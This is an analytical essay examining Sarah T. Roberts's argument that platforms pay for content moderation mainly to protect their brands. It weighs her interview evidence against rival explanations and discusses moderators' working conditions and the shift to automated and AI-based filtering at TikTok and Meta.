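# Sarah T. Roberts's argument that content moderation protects platform brands

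## What Roberts claims and the evidence behind it

Content moderation is the work of deciding which user posts a website keeps, removes, restricts or labels. On large commercial sites, paid workers do much of it. Sarah T. Roberts, an information studies scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argues that companies pay for moderation mainly to protect their brands and keep their sites attractive to advertisers, and that any protection users get is a side effect.

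Roberts worked in information technology for about fifteen years before starting a doctorate at the University of Illinois. In the summer of 2010 she read a short New York Times report about Caleris, an Iowa call center where hourly staff screened images that strangers had uploaded to other companies' websites. She asked friends and professors who studied the internet, and none knew of the work beyond that article. In her resulting dissertation, *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) named the job "commercial content moderation" to distinguish paid work for companies from the volunteer moderating that online communities had long done. Yale University Press published a book with the same main title in 2019, according to UCLA's *Sarah T. Roberts* profile page.

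### Who moderates, and how a post reaches them

The work has no single industry. In the dissertation, Roberts sorts it into four settings.

| Setting | Where people work | Terms of work |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | At the platform's own offices | The best pay of the four, though many workers are contractors on fixed terms |
| Boutique | At, or remotely for, a specialist firm that manages other companies' online presence | Anything from a permanent post to pay by the job |
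| Call center | In large outsourcing centers, with the Philippines the leading host in 2014 | Usually a job with the center, which holds the contract with the platform |
| Microlabor site | Anywhere, through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | Pay per item, as low as one US cent an image, with no employer |

A company may use several of these at once, with contractors at headquarters handling part of the queue and a center in Manila handling the rest. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Behind the Screen* event, after the book came out, Roberts put the global workforce at perhaps 100,000, based on the staff numbers that Google and Facebook publish.

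Boutique moderation firms are the clearest evidence for the brand argument. Their typical clients are companies outside the technology business that run a comment section or Facebook page as a sideline. eModeration, a British firm that Roberts describes, had customers including Hyundai, HSBC and LEGO. These firms sell moderation together with brand management, so their clients are explicitly buying brand protection. The firms may also post comments to start friendly conversations about a client's products. It is harder to establish that large social media platforms moderate for the same reason, and most of Roberts's evidence on that point comes from one Silicon Valley company, which she calls MegaTech to protect the people who spoke to her.

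A video uploaded to MegaTech usually stayed live until a viewer flagged it. The flag sent the video through automated checks, including filters for pornography. If the software neither cleared nor removed it, the video joined a queue for human review. A moderator took videos from the queue in batches of ten, saw each video as a sheet of about thirty still images, and pressed a key that matched a rule in the company's internal policy. Max Breen, a former moderator whose name is also a pseudonym, told Roberts that he got through 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, which allows 14 to 19 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift.

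Moderators passed doubtful cases to a second tier and videos in unfamiliar languages to separate queues. They reported child abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. Above them, a group of four or five permanent employees called Security and Policy, or SecPol, wrote the rules.

### How the wording changed

Roberts has put her claim in several ways since 2014, and they are not equivalent.

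Early in the dissertation, Roberts writes that moderation protects a company's brand, keeps the company within the law, and maintains an audience willing to visit and upload. She does not rank these functions until some ninety pages later, in the chapter on MegaTech, where she writes that internal policies often reflected the company's need for "brand protection first", together with an American understanding of free speech. That sentence describes only one firm, and "often" allows for exceptions.

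In the book chapter *Commercial Content Moderation: Digital Laborers' Dirty Work*, Roberts (2016) extended the claim to large social media firms. She wrote that their policies balance attracting users and advertisers, meeting legal demands and local norms, and staying profitable and appealing to shareholders. The policies serve these purposes "first and foremost", ahead of any goal of social justice or advocacy. This claim is firmer than the one in the dissertation, but also broader. It still includes legal compliance, and the brand is now one of several commercial considerations. In a milder encyclopedia entry, *Content Moderation*, Roberts (2017) wrote that a platform's rules reflect its brand and reputation, and gave legal liability as a reason for enforcing them.

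A year later, Roberts made the most sweeping version of the argument in *Digital detritus* (2018), an article for the online journal First Monday. She argued that a post's potential to generate revenue is the key criterion, "the one to which all moderation decisions are ultimately reduced". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quoted the passage with approval.

The claim has changed in two ways. "All" has replaced "often", so taken literally, the claim would be refuted by a single decision made on other grounds. A defender could use the word "ultimately" to argue that every decision is indirectly about revenue, but the claim would then be very hard to test. Revenue has also replaced the brand, and the two can conflict. A shocking video may bring in advertising money this week and damage the company's reputation next month. A company protecting its reputation would take the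 video down, while a company counting the revenue from each post might keep it.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts again tied moderation to the brand, saying it was taking place "primarily as a function of brand management". She compared a platform to a television studio, saying CBS would not open its doors, switch on a camera and let passing New Yorkers do as they pleased. By saying "primarily", she allows that moderation has other purposes but ranks them lower. This is the fairest version of her claim to hold her to, and evidence could support or refute it.

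### The argument in steps

Roberts's argument starts with how platforms make money. She told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that social media companies are advertising firms whose business is to connect users with advertisers. Users come back only if they expect something new, and the companies make little of it themselves. Roberts calls the platforms empty vessels that the public fills. They therefore need a constant supply of user-generated content, meaning the text, images and video that people upload, and are reluctant to restrict it. Roberts cited a computer scientist who had built one of the main tools for detecting child abuse images. He had observed that nobody in the boardrooms he visited ever proposed slowing uploads.

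A platform that lets anyone upload will receive material that drives users and advertisers away. But prurient or disturbing posts can also draw large audiences, as Roberts discusses in the 2016 chapter. One of her examples is a video that a Texas woman, Hillary Adams, posted to YouTube, which showed her father, a family court judge, beating her when she was a teenager. The video appeared to break YouTube's rules on shocking content and on violence against children, and it drew more than two million views there in two days. When Roberts rewatched this and similar videos for the chapter, she noticed advertisements running before a number of them. She concluded that the decision about what stays up must "at some level" be a monetary one.

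The advertisements show that YouTube could earn money from videos it had kept, but not that it kept them for the money. Roberts herself allows that reviewers may have missed some of these videos, or that the company may have tacitly accepted a role in publicizing abuse.

The last step in the argument is that companies settle such cases out of public view. Moderators at MegaTech worked from dozens of pages of internal rules that the company did not publish. Breen explained that users who know exactly where the line is will go right up to it. He also agreed that the public guidelines were vague, and said that this gave the company "wiggle room". Roberts argues that a visitor who comes across a racist video therefore assumes that this is simply what people post, when a paid reviewer may have examined it and let it stand. The company keeps the video's views without the public seeing that anyone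 decided to leave it up.

Roberts told the Council on Foreign Relations that people close to operations regard moderation as "mission critical". She also said that companies treated it as a cost center and an afterthought, which fits her argument awkwardly, since a company that moderated mainly to protect its brand might be expected to spend freely on the work and boast about it. Roberts explains that companies wanted to keep their discretion and did not want to account for how they used it. She may well be right, but a company that saw moderation as a legal chore to complete as cheaply as possible would also be expected to spend little and stay quiet.

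### The blackface videos at MegaTech

Roberts illustrates the trade-off mainly with videos of people in blackface. MegaTech's internal policy did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. Moderators could challenge rules at weekly meetings with SecPol. Breen, who is white and was 24 when Roberts interviewed him, challenged this policy repeatedly, with what he called "probably ten meltdowns". SecPol heard him out each time but never changed the policy, so moderators had to leave the videos up.

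Roberts explains the episode in commercial terms. She argues that platforms may appeal to free expression, but a profit motive always counterbalances that principle. If most users came to think a site was too restrictive, it would have fewer users to offer advertisers. MegaTech therefore erred toward allowing more racist content.

The case is indirect but reasonable evidence of a profit motive, because one of the company's own moderators argued at length that the material was hateful and the company kept it up anyway. It is weaker evidence of brand protection. Blackface is the kind of content that embarrasses an American company once a newspaper notices it, so a company concerned mainly with its reputation would have found it easy to decide to remove the material. Roberts could reply that a reputation for censorship also damages a brand, but that reply works only if "brand protection" is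 stretched to cover both keeping a video and removing it.

Breen also does not explain why SecPol disagreed with him. Its members may have feared losing users, or may have believed in a broad right to offend, which would match the free-speech values that Roberts attributes to MegaTech in her dissertation. Roberts used the same quotation from Breen in both works. In 2014 she placed it in a discussion of brand protection and American values, and in 2016 she used it to illustrate the profit motive. She had not interviewed anyone from SecPol who could have said which reading was correct.

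Josh Santos, who was finishing his year in the same job when Roberts spoke to him, provides stronger evidence for brand protection. He recalled that MegaTech used to leave Al-Qaeda's videos up. Then an article, he thought in the New York Times, said that the company allowed the group to upload, and only after that did SecPol write a policy on foreign terrorist organizations. As Santos understood SecPol's job, anything could stay on the site until it became a public relations or legal problem. By his account, publicity rather than any change in the videos prompted the policy. Still, this is one contractor's recollection of a decision that others made, and he also named legal trouble as a trigger.

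MegaTech's treatment of its most valuable uploaders is more direct evidence that revenue influenced moderation. Some popular users were "partners" who took a share of the advertising income from their videos. Three violations normally led to a ban, but when an important partner broke a rule, moderators could send the case to SecPol, which would contact the partner and explain the problem in more detail than the public guidelines did. Breen insisted that the offending video still had to come down, so by his account revenue reduced the penalty but barely changed the rule on content.

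Neither brand protection nor revenue explains another of Santos's stories. MegaTech kept graphic footage of the war in Syria online so that the world could see what was happening there, but it removed very similar footage of the drug war in Mexico. When Santos and a colleague complained, they were told that the Mexican material was not newsworthy enough. Santos attributed the difference to one member of SecPol who cared passionately about the Middle East. Caitlyn Brooks, the third MegaTech moderator in the study, had noticed the same double standard but did not know the reason for it. If Santos was right, one employee's convictions shaped policy on some of the most disturbing videos on the site, and the 2018 claim about "all" decisions is false for the company that supplied much of Roberts's evidence. If he was wrong, his mistake shows how little the moderators knew about their superiors'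 reasoning.

### What seven interviews can support

Roberts interviewed seven people between June 2012 and January 2013. Three were the MegaTech moderators, all contractors in their early twenties on one-year terms. Two worked for a Canadian boutique firm that she calls OnlineExperts. One was its chief operations officer, a former moderator, and the other was a moderator based in Scotland. The remaining two had worked for a digital news company on the US East Coast, one as a community manager who reviewed comments and one as an executive whose duties included brand management and staffing. Roberts met the news workers in person and spoke to the rest over Skype.

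Roberts had difficulty finding even seven moderators to interview. Flyers in the Iowa towns near Caleris produced no volunteers. Several of the moderators she interviewed were breaking nondisclosure agreements, so she disguised every name and company. She also closely read the websites where moderation firms advertise their services.

Roberts used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds a theory from interviews instead of starting with one to test. This suits content moderation, an occupation that, as far as she knew, no academic had studied empirically. But because the interviews helped produce her claim about brands, they cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

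The sample included nobody from a call center or a microlabor site, so it has no firsthand accounts from two of the four settings. Roberts acknowledged the gap, and by the time of her Council on Foreign Relations talk she had also spoken with moderators in the Philippines. In that talk she said that about six companies had told her they were certain they were MegaTech. The remark is informal, but it suggests that the working arrangements she described were common in Silicon Valley, though not why those companies had adopted them.

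On motive, the position of the interviewees matters more than their number. Someone who applies a rulebook to well over a thousand videos a day can describe the rules, their exceptions and their changes very well, but seldom learns why anyone adopted them. MegaTech told its contractors that they had as much say over policy as the permanent staff, but Santos did not believe it. The executive at the news company and the operations chief at OnlineExperts were closer to budget decisions, but neither ran a social media platform. Roberts's thirteen guiding questions covered hiring, training, daily tasks and feelings about the work. None was about why the company moderated or where its rules came from, although the conversations ranged well beyond the list.

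The effects of moderation also don't show why companies pay for it. Removing a beheading video may protect the platform's brand, reassure its advertisers, spare its users and satisfy a law all at once. The dissertation gives good evidence that moderation serves the three functions it describes. Showing that companies moderate "primarily" to protect their brands would take evidence that distinguishes between these purposes, such as records of how executives set budgets and rules, or decisions in which protecting the company's reputation conflicted with user safety or the law. The blackface rule and the Al-Qaeda rule come closest to that in Roberts's material, but in both cases the account comes from a contractor who did not take part in the decision.

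## What the argument implies for trust-and-safety work and AI filtering

If a company moderates mainly to protect its brand, it has good reason to keep the work cheap and out of sight. Roberts found both conditions in the lower ranks of trust and safety, the industry's name for the teams that write and enforce rules on user conduct. In a 2019 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts described commercial content moderators as low-paid, low-status workers on limited terms. They often work for a contractor instead of the platform, and many in the United States lack significant benefits. Many also sign nondisclosure agreements. These are routine in Silicon Valley, but Roberts said companies take them especially seriously for moderators.

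### Speed, pay and secrecy

Moderators in Manila told Roberts that they once had about 30 seconds to review each item but now had only 10 to 12. Over an eight-hour shift, that increases the number of items from about 960 to at least 2,400. Roberts described the change as more than doubling the workload, or halving pay relative to output.

The brand argument explains the secrecy around moderation well. A company that wants its site to look like a place where people simply post doesn't want moderators to talk about what they removed. The argument explains speed quotas less well. A moderator with ten seconds to decide is more likely to leave up something vile or delete a famous war photograph, and either mistake can embarrass the company. Roberts thought the quotas looked good on a balance sheet but otherwise benefited nobody. Ordinary cost-cutting would explain them.

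Outsourcing has more than one cause. Roberts said that companies choose places where organized labor is weak, such as the Philippines, whose colonial history also left it with many speakers of American English. But she also said that German law had forced platforms to open centers in Germany, with staff who knew the language and culture.

Workers may also have different motives from their employers. A woman who moderated part-time for a news site told Roberts that she would slip away from a restaurant table to check what had come in, because she feared that unprepared readers would see the hate speech if she did not. She called herself a "sin-eater", after the poor villagers of English and Welsh folklore who ate bread passed over a corpse to take on the dead person's sins. She worked off the clock to protect readers, even though their protection may have been a side effect for the company.

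### What Roberts would change

Roberts's first remedy is better pay, which is also the one workers name first. In May 2019 Facebook announced a minimum of $15 an hour for its contractors' moderators in the United States, with higher rates in expensive cities. The promise did not cover moderators abroad. Roberts recalled that Google said it would reach the same minimum by 2022 and that the rest of the industry stayed silent.

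She also called for benefits, and for mental-health support that people could use discreetly. Some companies had brought in therapists, but a moderator who wanted help had to leave the queue and walk past the boss and colleagues to see one. Some workers suggested making the sessions mandatory. Moderators were already squinting at their screens to judge how much blood a video contained without taking in the detail. Software could help by muting the sound, removing the color, or blurring the picture until the worker asked to see it. It could also let moderators skip a category, such as child abuse, on days when they could not face it.

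Roberts's last suggestion was to present moderators to the public as skilled curators instead of hiding them like cleaners, and she joked about a "sommelier of the internet". This might cost less than higher wages, but a company that introduces its curators admits that someone chose what visitors see, and must then answer for those choices. If Roberts is right about why companies hide the work, they would resist this change more than the others. Her brand argument makes the other remedies look more promising, since a company that cares about its reputation should respond to bad press. Roberts attributed Facebook's pay announcement partly to criticism of the company.

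### Why companies want machines

Companies usually justify automation by scale, and Roberts agrees that even 100,000 moderators can look at only a tiny portion of what people upload. She also sees motives that companies discuss less openly. Their business is building software, and a machine does not resist a rule, make its own choices or tell journalists, academics and regulators what the company is doing. She concluded that "we should be suspicious about some of the motives".

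The nondisclosure agreements suggest that companies did worry about leaks. But Roberts did not cite a document or an executive to show that this worry influenced any company's decision to automate. In *Abuse*, an essay on one such system, Roberts (2021) gave more conventional motives: legal liability, brand damage, and the burnout and harm that moderators suffer. The last is a reason to automate for the workers' sake, because software that removes the worst images spares moderators from seeing them.

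### PhotoDNA and the limits of matching

The system in the essay is PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child abuse images. In 2008 Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children invited Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, to a meeting with technology companies about such images on their platforms. The center already held about a million images and videos. People who trade this material tend to recirculate the same files, so Farid saw that software could search for copies without having to understand what a picture showed. The technique, hash matching, has four steps:

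1. Software computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, for each known image in a database.
2. When someone uploads a picture to a participating service, the software computes a fingerprint for that picture too.
3. The software compares the new fingerprint with those in the database.
4. If it finds a match, the service treats the upload as a copy and removes it.

An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Farid's advance was a fingerprint that still matches after someone edits or compresses the picture.

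Microsoft began using PhotoDNA in 2009, followed by Facebook in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Roberts quotes Farid's figures for 2016, when a database of about 80,000 images led to the removal of more than 10 million. Nobody disputed a removal. That record is impressive, although people who upload child abuse images have an obvious reason not to appeal.

A newly made image has no fingerprint in the database, so PhotoDNA cannot catch it. Moderators therefore still had to identify new material, and Roberts writes that every moderator she had spoken to in nine years of research had encountered some. She also points out that because matching relies on a permanent archive, records of a child's abuse survive indefinitely, and that it is unclear how many victims know this.

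Roberts finds commercial motives in how Microsoft marketed the system. Its web page invited companies to help stop the spread of the images and "protect your business", and she reads this as treating the two aims as practically equivalent. The slogan shows that Microsoft expected its customers to care about protecting their businesses, but not that they cared about their brands in particular. A business also needs protection from prosecution, and Roberts says that this material creates the greatest legal liability for platforms.

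Farid is also the source of the remark that nobody in the boardrooms he visited proposed slowing uploads. Roberts's essay quotes a narrower statement from him, that at the 2008 meeting he repeatedly heard how hard it was to remove the images "without interfering with the business interests" of the companies present. Roberts explains that Farid could see that slower uploads, more human reviewers and a different business model were not up for debate. She noted a later exception in her 2019 talk. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook seriously questioned whether everyone should be able to broadcast live.

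### Filters that judge new posts

Software has to evaluate new material rather than match it to known posts. Companies mainly use classifiers and language models for this, and both require different input from people than hash matching does.

| Method | What people supply | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | A database of known images | Compares fingerprints | Misses anything new |
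| Classifier | Many posts that people have already labeled | Scores a new post for the likelihood that it breaks a rule | Does badly on posts unlike its examples, and a new rule usually needs new examples |
| Language model | A written policy | Reads the post against the policy and gives a judgment | Can misread the post or the policy, and small changes of wording can alter the result |

In 2019 Roberts doubted that machines could replace human judgment. Internal rulebooks contained nested exceptions. One rule was to delete an exposed nipple unless the picture showed breastfeeding, but to delete even a breastfeeding picture if it was sexualized. She said people could keep all this in mind at once, but computers could not. She recalled visiting a computer vision laboratory in 2010, where a researcher pointed to an oak table and said his team was working on getting a computer to recognize it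 as a table. She also reported that automated tools flagged so much material that companies needed more people to review it.

That was a fair account of the technology of the time, but it is now out of date. Language models can apply layered written rules of this kind, and large platforms now use them for much of the work. Roberts wrote in 2021 that automated tools "may one day largely supersede" human moderators.

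However good the software, a company still has to decide how strict to make it. In an invented example that is not Roberts's own, users upload 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of which break the rules, and the company can choose between two filters.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Total cost if only misses count | 1,000 | 3,000 |
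| Total cost if each wrongful removal counts as a fifth of a miss | 4,960 | 3,396 |

A company that counts only misses picks the strict filter. If it treats each wrongful removal as a fifth as bad as a miss, the lenient filter is the better choice, as it is for any weight above about a ninth.

A company concerned with how its site looks to visitors and advertisers has a reason to count only the posts its filter wrongly leaves up. Everyone can see a beheading video that stays up, but, as Roberts points out, users can rarely tell what a platform has deleted. She also argues that the company depends on a constant supply of uploads, and people whose posts keep vanishing may stop posting. Commercial motives could therefore favor a strict filter or a lenient one. A company that cared only about its users' safety might also choose the strict filter, so the choice is weak evidence of motive unless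 the company discloses how it weighs the two kinds of mistake.

### Moderators and their replacements in 2025 and 2026

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The TUC, the British federation of trade unions, counted more than 400 job losses and told members of Parliament that all of them were on the trust-and-safety team. According to The Independent, the House of Commons science and technology committee complained that the greater use of AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators.

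Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, told the committee in November that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective through "AI, third parties and specialist teams". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that the company had presented no credible data for this, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Law's mention of third parties suggests that some of the work was going to outside firms rather than software, as in the outsourcing that Roberts studied.

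In July 2026 TikTok cut trust-and-safety staff for the second year running, with job losses in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In August it announced that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). The same month it began offering redundancy terms in Dublin, where about 300 workers were to leave overall despite 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs at both companies in Ireland and Spain, with part of the work moving elsewhere as they turned to AI.

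TikTok cut its moderators for the European Union by 41 percent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to staff numbers it files under the EU's Digital Services Act (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). In that half-year, the company removed about 104 million uploads there, 94.1 percent of them without human review.

TikTok's accuracy figures are harder to interpret. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy in its European moderation and about 27.8 million removals. For the second half, it said that 97.6 percent of automated decisions had later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The drop may not mean the software got worse, because the later report counted comments for the first time and its 97.6 percent covers only automated decisions.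 If the 97.6 percent rate held for the automated share of the 112 million removals in the later report, TikTok's systems mistakenly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

These percentages measure wrongful removals and leave out misses. In a letter to the Commons committee, TikTok (2026) gave figures on speed instead. Of the misinformation videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, 93 percent had no views, up from 80.1 percent a year earlier. That is a gain for users, but the percentage covers only videos that TikTok found. The letter included no rate of wrongful removal. Roberts had described trust and safety as an afterthought, but TikTok reported spending a large sum on it in 2025, $2 billion.

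The same European law lets users take disputed decisions to independent bodies. These bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate for moderation in general or for AI in particular.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relaxed parts of its moderation in 2025 and announced a broader shift to AI in March 2026. Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and deploy new systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the vendors include Accenture and that the new tools use large language models. Meta said that in early tests its AI caught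 twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Without the starting error rate, the second figure could mean a fall from 10 percent to 4 or from 1 percent to 0.4. People would still help make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to the company (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The Financial Times found that Meta aimed to replace more than 90 percent of the review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). A Chinese account of the same investigation put the potential savings at billions of dollars a year (凤凰网科技, 2026, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*).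 Savings on that scale support Roberts's view of moderation as a cost center. In 2019 she observed that people were still cheaper than software for many companies. Once that changed, a company that saw moderators mainly as an expense could be expected to replace them.

Her suspicion that companies also value machines because they can't talk about the work is harder to test. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton about the pornography, terrorism and child abuse she had screened, and said she would never let her own children use the app. With fewer moderators, fewer people can give such accounts. But automation can also leave more records to inspect. European law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation decision that affects a user, whether a person or a machine made it. An outsider can learn more from such a record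 than from an undocumented ten-second decision in Manila, if the company describes its reasons accurately.

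## Other explanations of why platforms moderate

Several scholars have studied the same companies as Roberts and given other reasons for moderation. None denies that money matters, but they disagree with her about how much it explains. Defenders of the platforms separately question whether a commercial motive is objectionable.

### Moderation as the product

Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research who has written with Roberts, thinks moderation is central to what platforms provide, rather than a way to protect their brands. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, calls it "the commodity that platforms offer". In an excerpt from the book, Techdirt's *Moderation Is The Commodity*, he points out that anyone could build a site where people post whatever they like, but it would soon fill with hate and pornography, and its users would leave. The platform would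 then have no brand to protect. In his view, Facebook and YouTube improve on the open web by removing some posts, recommending others and featuring a few.

Gillespie gives two examples of how moderation can affect a company's fortunes. Friendster, an early social network, kept deleting the profile of Tila Tequila, who had become popular there for her revealing photos. After the fifth deletion, in 2003, she moved to the new site MySpace and took 40,000 followers with her. In 2016, Google, Salesforce and Disney each considered buying Twitter but declined, and some financial journalists wondered whether harassment on the site had made it unsellable.

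Roberts agrees that platforms need moderation. She worked as a staff researcher at Twitter in 2022, according to UCLA, and that October she said that a social media platform without moderation was "just an absurdity" (Marketplace's *Under Elon Musk’s leadership, Twitter faces content moderation challenges*, 2022). For her, the question was which content a company would allow.

Roberts could also reply that Gillespie explains why a platform must moderate at all, but not why it chooses one set of rules over another. She could argue that this choice depends on who pays, and on social media the advertisers pay. Gillespie concedes much of this. He writes that keeping many people on the site for as long as possible matters more to platforms than speech or community. That is closer to Roberts's 2018 wording, about the revenue a post can bring in, than to her usual wording about brands.

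### Free speech and corporate responsibility

Section 230, a US law of 1996, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. *Recovering Tech's Humanity* (Sylvain, 2019) explains that courts have read it to mean that platforms need not remove user content they had no hand in creating. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, wanted to know why platforms moderate anyway. Over three years, she interviewed current and former employees, including the executives who built the moderation systems at YouTube and Facebook. In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) concluded that three things had shaped those systems: a belief in free speech, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the need to match users' expectations to stay in business.

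Her best evidence for the first comes from disputes with governments. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer in charge of YouTube's policies, dealt with two of them soon after Google bought the site in 2006. Thailand threatened to block YouTube over videos that mocked its king. Wong flew there, saw how deeply people revered the king, and agreed to hide the videos inside Thailand, except those that criticized the military. Turkey blocked YouTube over videos insulting Kemal Atatürk, the country's founder. Google offered to hide the ones that broke Turkish law from users in Turkey. When the government later demanded that Google remove them worldwide, Google refused and Turkey blocked the site again.

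A company interested only in keeping its markets open might have given way both times. Roberts could reply that letting one government censor the whole world would have damaged YouTube's reputation everywhere else, though this too is a reconstruction. Some of Klonick's own material supports that reading. Alexander Macgillivray, Twitter's general counsel from 2009 to 2013, fought government demands for users' data. He may have done so on principle, but he was also describing Twitter's brand when he said in 2012, "We value the reputation we have for defending and respecting the user's voice," and added that it affected how people chose between Twitter and other services.

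Klonick largely agrees with Roberts about why platforms remove content. She writes that "the primary reason companies take down obscene and violent material" is the threat it poses to advertising profits. The companies' free-speech beliefs mostly explain what they leave up. In a later essay, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, she describes her article as an account of "multiple, and at times conflicting, motivations". Roberts's argument also allows for several motives, as long as the commercial one usually takes priority.

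These motives are hard to tell apart in the work of YouTube's first moderators. In the summer of 2006, a team of ten called the SQUAD (Safety, Quality, and User Advocacy Department) reviewed flagged videos around the clock. Under written rules that fitted on one sheet, they had to remove animal abuse, blood, nudity and pornography. For everything else they asked themselves, "Can I share this video with my family?" The question was not about advertisers, and YouTube was not yet making a profit.

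But Buni and Chemaly (2016), in their investigation for Type Investigations, describe the team's job as protecting YouTube's young brand. Julie Mora-Blanco, one of its ten members, told them it was "to keep us from becoming a shock site". The founders wanted a place for everyone, and whether a video is fit for the family is a good test for such a site. The moderators used that test to make decisions, but it doesn't explain why YouTube paid them to do so.

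In June 2009 Mora-Blanco's team had to decide whether to remove a video of Neda Agha-Soltan, a 26-year-old Iranian woman, dying from a gunshot during a protest in Tehran. YouTube would normally have removed it under its rules on violence, but the team judged it politically important. Within a day, the team had worked with the lawyers to create an exception for newsworthy footage and had put the video behind a warning. YouTube also had a competitive reason to keep the video, which was drawing heavy traffic to rival sites that already had it.

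### What the staff say

People who work in trust and safety often say they aim to prevent harm. Gillespie found the policy staff he interviewed "genuinely committed to their work". Some saw warning engineers who had not imagined how people would abuse their tools as part of their job.

Brand protection poorly explains a decision by Charlotte Willner's team at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. A user was posting fetish comments about cooking Barbie-sized women in a stew pot. The team asked whether the comments were a real threat, reasoned that a full-size woman would not fit in the pot, and left them up. It removed the account only when the user began uploading more explicit material that broke the rules. No advertiser would have wanted the original comments on the site, but the team kept them because it was judging whether they posed a risk of harm.

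A moderator can also act on conscience without the company's agreement. A former screener at a large video site, who had taken part in Roberts's research, told Type Investigations that before he left he quietly began removing blackface videos that policy allowed. His removals were moderation, but they are not evidence of the company's motives.

Roberts responded to this argument in an interview reposted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*. She granted that companies "cared enough" to build an apparatus for designing their policies. She described keeping bad material away from people as a "great side-benefit", but said the work ultimately served the brand, so that the platform could remain "a site where advertisers might want to come". Employees can be sincere without contradicting this view, because it concerns why the company funds their jobs.

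Mora-Blanco's later experience at Twitter supports the distinction. She worked there from 2010 to early 2015 and remembers strong appreciation for the trust-and-safety team, which had plenty of ideas but little engineering support. According to her and a former Twitter engineer, the company had no engineer dedicated to harassment before 2014. Brian Pontarelli, who ran a firm selling moderation software, said many companies reason that "I don't really care unless it causes me to lose money", though as a seller he had his own reasons to be frustrated with them.

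Companies' public explanations deserve similar caution. In leaked rules, TikTok told moderators to limit the reach of people who looked old, ugly, fat or disabled, and of videos filmed in slums. TikTok said the aim was to prevent bullying, but it had written in the documents that such posts would "decrease the short-term new user retention rate", as Elinor Carmi recounts in Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), *Expanding the debate about content moderation*. This is better evidence of motive than a contractor's recollection because the company wrote the reason down, but the reason it gave was growth, and it did not mention advertisers.

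Still, Roberts's distinction between the employee's motive and the company's can be overstated. A company has no convictions apart from those of the people who run it, and few of them write its rules. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told Poynter (2023) that policy writers are a tiny fraction of the people who work in trust and safety. When a few employees decide what hundreds of millions of people may post, their beliefs can shape the rules even if the company hired them for commercial reasons.

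### What the law requires

Of the rival explanations for moderation, legal duty depends least on anyone's state of mind. Mora-Blanco remembered child abuse footage as the only black-and-white part of her job at YouTube, because the law set the procedure. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law, and a US company that finds such material must report it even if no one outside the company would ever have known about it.

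US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but it does not require them to search for it. Companies that adopted PhotoDNA, which detects known images of this kind, were therefore doing more than the law required. Legal duty explains why companies report the material better than it explains why they search for it.

European law requires more of platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must let people report illegal content and can lose their protection from liability if they fail to act on illegal content they know about. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps against illegal content and to protect children from some legal material. Both laws carry fines based on worldwide revenue.

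Klonick (2025), in *Big Speech*, argues that the EU law effectively committed companies to expensive moderation in Europe. Without the law, Europe would be a natural place to cut costs, because Facebook earns much less from a European user than from a North American one. If so, companies do some moderation because of the law that they would not do out of commercial interest alone. But the law constrains companies less than she suggests. TikTok could make its deep cuts to EU moderators while the law was in force, because it requires a result and largely leaves staffing to the company.

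For each decision in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, the platform must state whether the content was illegal or broke the company's own terms. Platforms have overwhelmingly cited their terms. This doesn't show that the law explains very little of what they do, because the stated ground for a decision doesn't establish whether the motive was legal or commercial.

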